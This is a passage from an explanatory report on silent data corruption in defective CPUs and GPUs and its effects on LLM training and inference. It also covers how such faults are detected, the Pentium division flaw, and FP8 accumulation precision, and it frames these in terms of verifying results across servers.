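| SIMD1 | 1 | 5 | Matrices of 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| FPU3 | 1 | 2 | 64-bit floating-point arithmetic |
| CNST2 | 24 | 8 | Transactional memory |

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for why these five features stand out. The features may be more fragile because they are complex and take up a lot of the chip. Or other parts may fail just as often but crash the machine, so their errors aren't silent.

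*Veritas* gives evidence for both. Chatzopoulos and colleagues built a simulator that models the individual logic gates in a CPU's arithmetic units. In each simulated chip, they fixed the output of one gate permanently at 0 or 1, then ran 30 ordinary programs to the end. They simulated about 225,000 faulty chips across five CPU models.

A fault in an integer adder was the least likely to corrupt a result silently. Programs use these adders to calculate memory addresses and control which instructions run next, so a wrong sum often leads to a crash. Vector and floating-point units mostly handle the data itself. One wrong product in a matrix multiplication will almost certainly change the output and will never cause a crash. A multiplier also has about 30 times as many gates as an adder, so there are more places for a flaw.

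Chatzopoulos and colleagues then compared the simulation with tests that stressed one kind of unit at a time on Meta's machines. Vector units produced silent errors at hundreds to thousands of times the rate of integer adders. The two experiments ran independently, so their agreement is fairly good evidence for this ranking.

The simulation is less useful for estimating how often errors occur. It assumes every gate is equally likely to be defective and that the fault is always present, which the researchers intend as an upper limit. It also covers only arithmetic units, so it can't reproduce the coherence faults Alibaba found. Inferring the failing unit from a failing instruction is also risky. Vavelidou and colleagues found errors in vector instructions on 46 servers, but 31 of those also made errors in other kinds of instruction. Someone who had run only vector tests might have wrongly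 blamed the vector unit.

### What the wrong numbers look like

Wang and colleagues compared wrong results from defective processors with the correct ones, bit by bit, and found that a given processor running a given test tends to flip the same bits whatever the input. In one test on one processor, every error was in the last bit. Researchers who simulate hardware errors often assume that every bit is equally likely to flip, independently of the others, which is reasonable for errors caused by radiation but not for those caused by defective chips.

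A fault that always flips the same bit can cause different numerical errors. In binary, 156 is 10011100 and 142 is 10001110. If a fault flips the fourth bit from the left, 156 becomes 140 and 142 becomes 158, so the first answer is 16 too low and the second is 16 too high. Someone who looked only at the decimal numbers might not suspect a common cause, but comparing the correct and corrupted values in binary shows that the same bit flipped in both.

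The pattern isn't universal. On some processors the errors cluster around the middle of the number or towards its low end, and in tests such as hashing, where one early mistake scrambles the whole output, they spread over every bit. In about 59% of the processor-test combinations shown in the longer account of the Alibaba work, more than half of the errors occurred at fixed positions. *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, by team members Wang and Zhang, argues that many defences work poorly because their assumptions don't match what happens in production.

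Errors in floating-point numbers are usually small. A 64-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, 11 for its exponent and 52 for its fraction, which holds the significant digits. Flipping the first bit of the fraction changes the number by up to 50%. This maximum halves with each subsequent bit, so flipping any of the last 40 changes the number by less than 0.02%. Wang and colleagues found that 99.9% of errors were that small, compared with a little over 60% if flips were spread evenly across all 64 bits.

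The longer account, which adds three more processors to the study, revises this. In it, 97.5% of errors in 64-bit numbers are below 0.01%, and a few results are not valid numbers at all. The change suggests that the exact percentages depend a lot on which few chips a study includes, though the general pattern held.

| Type of number | 27 processors | 30 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating-point | 99.9% of errors under 0.02% | 97.5% under 0.01% |
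| 32-bit floating-point | 80.25% under 5% | Half under 2.7% |
| 32-bit integer | 40.2% over 100% | 35.37% over 100% |

An error of 0.01% won't matter much in a rough estimate, but it can have a large effect if a program uses the number to choose between two actions. Such errors are also difficult to catch. A client who treats two answers as equal if they agree to within 0.1%, to allow for rounding, would accept nearly all of these 64-bit errors, but a protocol that requires identical bits would expose them. Integer errors can be large, as Facebook found when a file size of 156 came out as 0.

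### Heat, workload and how often errors occur

Some defective processors make errors frequently. Wang and colleagues studied combinations of processor and test, and found error rates ranging from one in 100 minutes to hundreds per minute. The rate was above one per minute in 51.2% of the combinations. In production, one defective processor caused an Alibaba service to report invalid data 26 times in about four and a half hours.

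The rarer errors often depend on temperature. On six of the 27 processors, the error frequency rose exponentially with temperature. In one test, the processor MIX1 failed only above 59°C, which is within its normal working range but well above its idle temperature of about 45°C. Several days of testing below 59°C produced no errors.

Heat explained several puzzling failures. One core shared no defective part with its neighbours but failed only when they were busy, because they heated it up. Another processor failed test Y when it ran after test X but not before it, because X left the chip hot. On a third, errors became rarer after an update made the testing software more efficient, so that it produced less heat.

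A server that re-runs part of a job for a dispute may not reproduce the original error, partly because the machine may have cooled by then.

Workload may affect the error rate independently of temperature. Wang and colleagues found that the tests that failed used the defective instruction far more often than other tests did, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. They also varied the load on the defective processor while using other cores to keep the temperature nearly constant, and errors became more frequent as the load increased.

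Vavelidou and colleagues argue that whether a program fails depends more on the instructions that run just before the failing one than on how often the program uses that instruction. They looked at 22 servers on which only one program had revealed the fault. On 13 of them, some other program used the failing instruction more often without an error. Even with fixed inputs, the time until the first error on one server varied from seconds to nearly an hour.

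The two findings are compatible. Running the same program harder gives a fault more chances to appear, but a different program may never create the right conditions, however often it uses the instruction. The 22 servers are also a selected group, since a fault that any heavy use could trigger would probably have shown up in more than one program. Still, the result suggests that a processor may still be defective after passing a test that repeats one instruction millions of times.

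### Can a server check its work on the same chip?

A server could check a result by running the calculation again on another core of the same CPU. Whether this helps depends on how many of the cores are defective, and the companies disagree about that. Google considers chips with several bad cores rare. Wang and colleagues found that about half of their defective processors had only one bad core, while in the other half every core was affected.

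They suggest that their tests are better at finding coherence faults, which can affect all cores because the cores share the hardware involved. This is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, because only eight of the 27 processors had consistency faults, and at least one of those had a single bad core. Half the processors had defects in every core, so the rest of that half must have had faults in arithmetic or logic.

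All 16 cores of the processor MIX1 failed the same tests, apparently because of the same part in each core. Each core has its own copy of that part, and all 16 copies are very unlikely to have failed independently. Wang and colleagues suspect the chip's design or manufacture. A manufacturing process that left the whole chip slightly slow would be consistent with this pattern.

The cores' failure rates differed by up to several orders of magnitude, which suggests another reason for the disagreement. If one core fails every minute and another once a week, an hour-long test will probably detect only the first. Some of the chips reported to have one bad core may have had more.

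Repeating the work on another core is therefore a weaker check than repeating it on another chip, and repeating it on the same core can be even weaker. Govindaraju describes a core that made a consistent error in AES, a standard encryption method. The core could correctly decrypt data it had encrypted itself, but decrypting that data on any healthy machine produced gibberish.

A simplified cipher shows how this can happen. A machine encrypts a number by adding a secret value that it computes from a key, and decrypts it by subtracting the same value. The correct value is 7, but the faulty core always computes 9. It encrypts 20 as 29, then decrypts 29 by subtracting 9 and gets 20 back, because the two errors cancel. A healthy machine subtracts 7 from 29 and gets 22.

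A common way to test processors is to encrypt data, decrypt it and compare the result with the original. Vavelidou and colleagues list this check among those in Google's public test programs. The core that Govindaraju describes would pass if it did both the encryption and the decryption, so an honest operator could run the check on every file, find no errors and still deliver data that nobody else can read.

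## How do silent faults in AI accelerators affect model replicas?

When several replicas of a model train together, one defective chip can damage all of them, because they average their results at every step. They then hold the same wrong weights, so comparing them shows no difference. Experiments on defective hardware suggest that the damage is usually small, but one model answered every test question wrongly.

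An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Most are GPUs, and Google makes its own kind, the TPU. The 2021 reports from Google and Facebook gave evidence of faults in CPUs but only a warning about accelerators. Direct evidence came later, mostly from companies that train large language models (LLMs) on thousands of chips at once.

### How often silent errors disturb training

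Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, that it could expect silent data corruption to affect training on its TPUs every week or two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training at Meta on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). That is one every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

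Meta's count is probably too low, because it includes only errors that interrupted the job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents found by checking calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. Only three of them had shown up as failures.

For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google immediately re-ran any training step whose metrics looked suspicious, about 0.25% of all steps, and confirmed hardware corruption in 6% of those. That is roughly one training step in 6,700, but this method misses corrupted steps whose metrics looked normal. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions from numerical problems or silent data corruption, 5.5% of the total, in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. This count isn't directly comparable with Meta's six because it may include numerical problems unrelated to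 hardware.

### Twenty-three defective GPUs

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the faulty chips themselves. The researchers, from ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, studied 23 GPUs with confirmed silent faults from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed numerical checks in offline tests that used production workloads. The other 13 were found when training crashed or went visibly wrong.

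Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Alibaba, by contrast, caught about 90% of its defective CPUs before they went into production. Zheng and colleagues blame wear rather than manufacturing flaws, and the manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance. The dates are weak evidence for this, since a GPU could have had a flaw from the start that no input had yet triggered. But errors tended to become more frequent once they had begun, which does suggest wear.

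The faults showed up in many kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in LLM training, but only four of the 23 GPUs first failed there. The others first failed in operations such as attention, normalization or moving data between parts of the model. When the researchers tested those four GPUs with different number formats, all four made errors in 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, and two also failed with 8-bit integers. Yet all four multiplied matrices correctly in the 16-bit formats that LLM training mostly uses, so a test that used only those formats would have missed their faults.

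Errors could also depend on the input values. When three defective GPUs repeatedly ran 32-bit matrix multiplications, two made errors across the whole range of inputs, while the third made them only within certain ranges. The third GPU's errors averaged less than 0.001, small enough for later calculations to hide.

When the researchers re-ran the workloads that had shown errors, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. Error counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy chips, so the GPUs' own monitoring did not help identify the faulty ones.

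### Why a hardware fault looks like a software bug

A silent error can cause a later crash in correct code. ByteDance trains models that send each piece of text to a few of their many subnetworks. The software counts how many pieces each subnetwork will receive, sets aside space for them and then sorts them. In one case, a faulty GPU made an error during this process. The sizes no longer matched, and the program stopped a few lines later with a message that pointed to correct code. Such messages lead engineers to look for a bug, and at ByteDance they often spent days or weeks looking.

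Other faults leave the job running. In one such case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint, and in six of them the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, suddenly jumped. The jumps came at different steps, whereas a bug in the code would usually cause them at the same step each time. The engineers eventually took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

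### How ByteDance finds the faulty GPU

ByteDance now uses a diagnosis system, SDCHunter, that works rather like a refereed dispute. It goes back to a recent checkpoint, divides the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. If all the hardware is healthy, both halves produce identical bits. Each copy of the model is spread over a chain of GPUs, so SDCHunter hashes the numbers that pass from one link to the next and looks for hashes that differ. This takes fewer than 100 training steps and narrows the fault to a small group of machines. The job can resume without them within an hour. Engineers then re-run the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compare the outputs layer by layer until they find the first difference.

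If the two halves disagree and nothing else shows which is right, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one copy is healthy. They acknowledge that the comparison fails if every copy is corrupted in the same way, but consider this unlikely because GPU defects are rare and independent.

The method also requires correct runs to match bit for bit. ByteDance therefore fixes the random numbers, the order of additions within each kernel and the order in which GPUs combine their results. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Google also requires its TPU systems to give strictly repeatable results, partly to help detect failures, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

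Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with tests that use artificial workloads:

| Test | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a general stress test | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| SDCHunter | 100% |

SDCHunter's 100% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison could include only GPUs that ByteDance already knew were defective, and SDCHunter is one of its main ways of finding them. When the researchers injected faults, it caught 91%. The artificial tests' scores are more informative, since every GPU they missed was defective. They missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, probably because they didn't use the kernels and inputs that had caused the original errors.

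Adding more checks can make a fault harder to find. When the researchers heavily monitored two of the defective GPUs, the GPUs made fewer errors, apparently because the monitoring changed the timing of the work. Ma and colleagues similarly found that one of their defective machines rarely made errors when they paused it for frequent comparisons, but made them at every step when they compared less often.

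### How one wrong gradient reaches every replica

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions and the software computes the loss. The backward pass then computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

Companies speed up training with data parallelism. Each replica is a full copy of the model that runs on its own GPU or group of GPUs and processes a different share of the data. The replicas then average their gradients and all make the same update, so their weights stay identical.

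Suppose there are four replicas, each with a weight of 2.00, and the optimizer subtracts a tenth of the gradient. Each replica should compute a gradient of 0.1, but a faulty GPU makes one of them compute 6.5. The average is

(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 6.5) / 4 = 1.7

| | Own gradient | Average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each healthy replica | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.83 |
| Faulty replica | 6.5 | 1.7 | 1.83 |
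| Every replica, if there were no fault | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.99 |

An engineer who compares the four replicas afterwards finds 1.83 in all of them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) raises this objection to an earlier recommendation to compare checksums of the weights across replicas. The comparison catches an error that a GPU makes while updating its own weights, because only that copy changes. But an error in the forward or backward pass goes undetected because it reaches every copy when the gradients are averaged.

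Comparing the gradients before averaging doesn't reliably identify a fault either. Replicas process different data, so their correct gradients differ, and a large gradient might be correct. Confirming a fault requires running the same data twice. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping an extra replica that repeats the work of a different training replica at each step.

Averaging also dilutes errors. With 1,000 replicas instead of four, the faulty gradient would raise the average only from 0.1 to about 0.106. Some errors are too extreme to dilute. If one replica produces a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0), the average is also NaN, and Meta warns that this can halt a whole cluster. Wrong gradients that look plausible may be worse, because they can spread through the cluster while training appears to progress, and engineers may need weeks or months to notice.

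Training software usually limits extreme updates by clipping, which scales down all the gradients if their overall size exceeds a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 1 would reduce the average from 1.7 to 1, which is still ten times too large. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that clipping can discard valid gradients. If the overall size comes out as infinite, the software multiplies the gradients by the threshold divided by infinity, which is zero. In a data-parallel job, one faulty replica could therefore erase a step's work on thousands of GPUs.

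A company that trains a model usually deploys copies of one final checkpoint on many servers. If a silent fault during training caused a bad update whose effects remain in that checkpoint, every copy inherits them, even on servers with perfect hardware. A client who sends a question to three of these servers and gets identical answers has good evidence that they ran the same weights correctly, but no evidence that those are the weights the training program should have produced.

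The replicas inside one training job therefore can't check each other the way separate servers can. Two servers that each do the whole job never average anything with each other, so a defective GPU in one doesn't affect the other's weights.

### What defective accelerators do to a model

A cloud provider gave Ma and colleagues access to 15 servers that had failed its tests because of silent errors. The researchers paired each faulty server with a healthy one and ran the same training on both. The healthy servers all produced bit-identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faults.

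To study individual calculations, the researchers overwrote the defective server's results with the correct ones after each part of the model, so that errors couldn't build up. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values from the forward attention calculation were wrong, while three servers made no errors in this test. Some wrong values were off by a factor of trillions, presumably because the correct values were close to zero. The combined effect on the gradients was modest, with a worst-case error of 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

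They then let the errors accumulate while training models from scratch. The loss was nearly identical on healthy and defective servers, but the weights steadily drifted apart. One server made no errors for about 450 steps. After its first error, its weights drifted about as fast as those on most of the other servers, even though error counts varied enormously between servers. So the speed of drift seems to depend mainly on the training process, which amplifies small differences whatever their source.

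Finally, they fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, which means training it further for particular tasks. On CosmosQA, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, the results included these:

| Where the model was fine-tuned | Correct answers | Answers that differ from the healthy server's |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy server | 90.79% | – |
| Healthy server, data in another order | 89.50% | 6.70% |
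| Defective server 8 | 89.84% | 6.23% |
| Defective server 6 | 0% | 100% |

On server 6, the loss jumped too close to the end of training for the model to recover. Models on other servers recovered from similar jumps that happened earlier. Server 6 produced normal models for two other tasks, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a server is safe for another.

Most of these errors hardly matter to someone who just wants a good model, because they changed its answers no more than shuffling the training data did. But in refereed delegation, even harmless drift counts as an error, so an honest operator could lose a dispute over a model that is just as useful as the opponent's.

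These experiments may overstate the typical damage, because each model trained entirely on one defective server. In a large job, the averaging would dilute that server's errors. The experiments may also understate the damage, because the training runs were short and the models fairly small. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) later trained models of different sizes on 12 defective servers, and their results suggest that size affects the damage. On one server, their standard model trained without errors, but a model with wider layers produced NaNs. Its training still broke down when they skipped the steps with NaNs.

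The effect of the faults also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At a low rate, the worst final loss on defective hardware was only 0.17% higher than on healthy hardware. At a rate ten times higher, five servers did significantly worse, and training failed completely on one. The higher rate also gave a better model on healthy hardware, so a company that picks its settings by testing them on healthy machines may choose the ones that leave it most exposed to faults.

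### What injected faults can show

Defective accelerators are hard to obtain and don't fail on demand, so many researchers corrupt values deliberately. This lets them choose where and when an error occurs and repeat the experiment.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a healthy GPU while it trained small language models. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. In the 16-bit format they used, flipping one exponent bit turns 0.1 into 1.6 and flipping another turns it into about 3.4 × 10^37, while flipping a fraction bit changes it by less than a third. Errors in the backward pass did far more harm than errors in the forward pass, because they go straight into the gradients.

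The harm also depended on how often the fault struck. For one kind of backward-pass fault, in a model with 60 million parameters (its adjustable weights), the results after 1,000 steps were:

| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs, with models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The researchers chose some of the most damaging faults and injected them far more often than they are reported in real training jobs, so this stress test does not predict how much such faults would set back ordinary training.

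In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the damage lasts by flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 values during 1% of training steps. Many errors in the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Errors in the backward pass did lasting damage almost wherever they occurred.

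This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues, who found little effect from forward-pass errors. The results may differ partly because Xia and colleagues corrupted many more values at once. They could also detect smaller effects, since the final losses of their fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005, compared with about 0.006 in the other study. A "lasting" difference by their measure can still be too small for a user to notice.

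Both studies used simple bit flips, and Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, give reason to doubt that real faults look like this. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, fixed one gate's value at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small programs. About 25,000 of the simulated faults silently corrupted the output, affecting 600 million values in all:

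| What happened to the value | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Became zero | 50.68% |
| Changed to another ordinary value | 48.31% |
| Became NaN or infinite | 1.01% |

Of the corrupted values that did not become zero, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit. Exponent bits flipped least often, although flips in these bits caused the damage in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments. A common safeguard, stopping the job when a NaN or infinity appears, would miss about 99% of the corrupted values, at least until they caused a NaN later.

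The share of zeros among corrupted values may be different in real programs. Tung and colleagues explain that many faults stopped the GPU from writing a result at all, so the output memory kept its initial zeros. Real programs often reuse memory, which might hold old data instead. The percentages also count corrupted values rather than faults, so a few faults that ruined much of the output have a large effect on them.

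Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tried to make error injection more realistic in *LLM-PRISM*. They simulated faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and used these patterns to inject errors into 7,664 training runs. Models mostly withstood infrequent faults, but faults in certain parts of the chip and in certain number formats could ruin training even at moderate rates. These results broadly agree with those of the simpler studies, which is some evidence that the simpler studies' main findings don't depend on unrealistic bit flips.

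Injecting errors can show how a given error affects a model, but not how often a real chip makes it. The choice of where to inject is a particular weakness. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted only matrix multiplications, while most of ByteDance's GPUs first failed in other kernels. Ma and colleagues added checksums to matrix multiplications on their defective servers, but the checksums didn't detect errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues take that as a sign that the faults lay elsewhere in the chip.

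Simulated faults can also make repairs look easier than they are. When Altenbernd and colleagues detected a harmful update, they recomputed the step with the fault switched off, and the final loss returned to normal. A defective GPU may make the same error again, so a company using this method should recompute the step on a different GPU.

### Wrong answers from deployed models

During inference, when a trained model answers requests, replicas serving different users don't average their results, so a faulty GPU affects only the requests it handles. A client can expose the error by sending the same request to a healthy replica and comparing the answers. This makes inference easier to check than data-parallel training, provided the weights are sound.

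An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing a score for each possible token. If it always picks the token with the highest score, many small errors don't affect the output. Suppose the top two tokens score 5.01 and 5.00. An error that lowers the first score by 0.005 doesn't change which token the model picks, but an error of 0.02 does. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may change too.

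Meta points out that one faulty device can affect thousands of users, and that corrupted results can bypass rules meant to protect privacy. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which injected random bit flips degraded LLM output more than researchers had expected, and larger models were no more resilient than smaller ones.

Companies often run models with 8-bit integers to save memory. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains that a fault in this arithmetic produces a valid but wrong integer. Integers have no equivalent of NaN, so software can't catch even the most extreme errors by checking for NaN. Two of the four GPUs that ByteDance tested with different number formats made errors in 8-bit integer arithmetic. But ByteDance found its defective GPUs through training workloads, so we don't know how often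 such GPUs cause wrong answers for users.

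## How can shared software or chip design make every server wrong?

Servers that share a library, a compiler or a chip design also share any mistake in it. Even if none of their chips is defective, a job that triggers the mistake gets the same wrong answer from every server, however many the client hires and however often they repeat the job.

### The Pentium division error

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a mistake in the circuit that divides numbers. Nearly all quotients were still right. The worst error that anyone has found comes from Coe (1994), an engineer who had designed similar circuits and posted his example on an internet discussion group. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, gives the values:

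| Calculation | Correct | Flawed Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 4195835 / 3145727 | 1.333820449136241 | 1.333739068902038 |
| 4195835 − 3145727 × (4195835 / 3145727) | 0 | 256 |

The quotient is off by about one part in 16,000, so only its first few digits are right.

Intel's previous processor, the 486, worked out a quotient one binary digit at a time. The Pentium used a faster method, SRT, which finds one base-4 digit at a time. At each step, the chip looks up a digit from −2 to 2 in a table. It subtracts that many times the divisor from what remains of the dividend, then multiplies the remainder by four for the next step. Because later digits can be negative, they can make up for a digit that was slightly too high. To divide 3 by 2, for example, the chip could start with either 2 or 1:

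2 − 2/4 = 1.5

1 + 2/4 = 1.5

It couldn't start with 0, though, because even if every later digit were 2, those digits would add up to only 2/3 (2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on).

The Pentium's table has 2,048 cells. The leading bits of the divisor and the remainder determine which cell the chip reads. Intel put 0 in the many cells that a division can't reach, but five cells that should have held 2 also held 0. When a division used one of those five cells, it lost more of the quotient than the later digits could make up.

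Intel said that a script had left out the five entries while copying the table into the chip's design. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this after reconstructing the table by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope. Sixteen entries were missing, 11 of them harmless, and the gaps are where they would be if someone had drawn one boundary of the table slightly too low. That points to a mathematical mistake more than a copying error, as Pratt had already suspected in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (2005).

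Pratt also explains why careful testing could miss it. Engineers try to test every part of a design, but they don't write tests for table entries they believe no division can reach. Random tests are more likely to catch it, but only about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong.

### Why comparing Pentiums didn't expose the error

The mathematician Thomas Nicely found the Pentium's division error while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. As a check, he computed each sum twice, once with the processor's floating-point unit and once with software that used integers to get 53 decimal places. On his Pentium both sums were wrong, but they differed by less than the rounding error he expected. The integer software still used floating-point arithmetic in a few places, so the seemingly independent check relied on the same faulty divider.

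In October 1994, Nicely noticed that the Pentium's sum differed from that of an older chip, a 486, by far more than rounding could explain. He used a binary search, much as a referee does in a dispute, to trace the difference to one pair of primes. The Pentium gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441.

He still had to rule out the compiler, the motherboard and the bus that connects the computer's parts. He got the same error in another programming language and in a spreadsheet. It also appeared on a second Pentium with a different manufacturer's motherboard, and on a third that was on display in an office-supply shop. A 486 with the same kind of bus divided correctly.

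Nicely already knew from the 486 that the Pentium's answer was wrong, so getting the same answer from three Pentiums helped convince him that the chip was at fault. A client who had hired only those three computers would have seen identical answers from machines with different owners and suppliers, and would have had good reason to trust them.

Suppose 99 servers use flawed Pentiums and one uses a 486. For Coe's division, a majority vote accepts the wrong answer, 1.333739. Refereed delegation accepts the correct answer, 1.333820, as long as the referee doesn't check the division on a flawed Pentium too. If all 100 servers use flawed Pentiums, both methods accept the wrong answer.

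Some chips sold as Pentiums did not have the error. Intel had quietly corrected the design before the news broke, and one software company found the error on only some of its Pentiums. Two servers with the same model of processor could therefore return different results, which would have protected a client by accident.

Some design errors affect only some copies of a chip. Early versions of Intel's 386 sometimes got 32-bit multiplications wrong at particular temperatures, voltages and clock speeds, because the layout left too little electrical margin. Intel sorted the chips and sold the bad ones for use with 16-bit software only. Comparing two servers would have been more useful against this error than against the Pentium's, which was the same every time for the same inputs, because one 386 might fail when another didn't.

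### How often the Pentium was wrong

Intel estimated that a typical user would get a wrong quotient once every 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested that it could happen every few days. Such estimates can differ so much mainly because the error depends on which numbers people divide.

Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, proves that only divisors with six consecutive ones in positions 5 to 10 of their binary form can trigger the bug. Such patterns are common just below certain round values. For example, Coe's divisor, 3,145,727, is one less than 3 × 2^20. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million.

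Nicely thought Intel's estimate was closer to the truth for ordinary users, and that seems right. But an average over many users is a poor guide to whether a particular job will hit the error. Servers that run the same job divide the same numbers, so if they all have the flawed chip, either all of them hit the error or none does.

Software could also avoid the error. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler developed a workaround that checks whether a divisor is at risk and, if so, multiplies both numbers by the same constant before dividing. This leaves the true quotient unchanged but keeps the division from using the missing entries. Building this workaround into a widely used library would have fixed the problem for every program that relied on it.

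### A compiler can make the same mistake everywhere

Nicely's search had begun in June 1994 with a different problem, when his count of the primes below 20 trillion didn't match the published figure. While looking for the cause, he found that his compiler, Borland C++ 4.02, produced wrong machine code with certain optimizations on. For some time he blamed the compiler for the bad count. He later concluded that the Pentium's divider had probably caused the bad count too, through an instruction that computes remainders.

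An error introduced by a compiler is in the compiled program, so it can affect every chip that runs the program. If a client sends the same compiled program to all her servers, mixing Pentiums with 486s doesn't protect her from that error, though compiling the source code with a different compiler might.

Software mistakes are also much more common. Nicely estimated that a wrong result on a Pentium was between 1,000 and a million times more likely to come from software than from the processor. He advised people to run critical calculations twice, "preferably on systems with different CPUs, operating systems, and application software". This is good advice, although programmers who work separately sometimes make the same mistakes.

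### Chips that agree on a less exact answer

Chips can also produce the same inaccurate answer when they work as designed. To save time and memory, AI companies increasingly use FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Multiplying two matrices in FP8 requires adding many products, and the running total needs many more than 8 bits to stay accurate.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, explains that Nvidia's H800 GPU kept only about 14 bits when it added FP8 products. In a preliminary test with random matrices and 4,096 products in each sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. Some FP8 software still used this low-precision addition by default.

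The loss occurs because the GPU lines up the products with the largest number in the sum and cuts off bits that extend too far right. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) measured the limit with specially chosen inputs. In Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, the FP8 unit keeps 13 bits after the binary point, while the newer B200 keeps 25.

Suppose a sum starts with 1 and then adds 4,095 products of 1/16,384 each. Each product needs 14 binary places, so Hopper's FP8 unit drops it, and the total never rises above 1. DeepSeek's workaround moves the partial total elsewhere on the chip after every 128 products and adds these partial totals in 32-bit arithmetic. The GPU then loses only the 127 small products in the same group as the 1.

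| How the GPU adds the products | Total |
|---|---|
| Hopper's FP8 unit alone | 1.0000 |
| Hopper with DeepSeek's workaround | 1.2422 |
| B200's FP8 unit | 1.2499 |
| Exact answer | 1.2499 |

This is an extreme case, since products in a real neural network vary in size and sign. But the behaviour comes from the chip's design, so ten Hopper servers running the same code would all return 1. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 H800s. Comparing results across those GPUs wouldn't have revealed the lost precision.

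The answer of 1 is correct if the client specified that particular FP8 operation on a Hopper chip, but it's 20% too low if she wanted the sum of the products. A protocol that checks whether servers followed the specification doesn't check whether the specification was accurate enough for her purpose.

The FP8 format doesn't specify how to add the products. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) points out that Intel's Gaudi accelerators follow the same FP8 specification as Hopper but always add in 32-bit arithmetic. Designs also vary outside FP8. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) found that three successive generations of AMD chips each handled the additions differently.

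Even on one chip, the result can depend on the software. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one of Hopper's FP8 instructions uses the 13-place adder, while another first converts the numbers to 16 bits and then adds them with 25 places. A client could therefore get different answers from servers with identical GPUs, or the same answer from servers with different GPUs. To interpret a match, she needs to know which instructions ran and on which chips.

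### When a correct update exposes old defects

A shared library can make several servers fail at about the same time even if its code is correct. Govindaraju describes a change to a low-level library at Google after which some calculations started to go wrong. The new code was correct, but it made heavier use of instructions that the machines had rarely run before. A small subset of machines had defective cores that executed those instructions incorrectly. Govindaraju calls the result "correlated disruption".

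This differs from the Pentium error because the servers share only the trigger. Machines without a defect still compute correctly, so a client who compares a defective server with a working one will see a difference. Two defective servers may also give different wrong answers, since each has its own defect.

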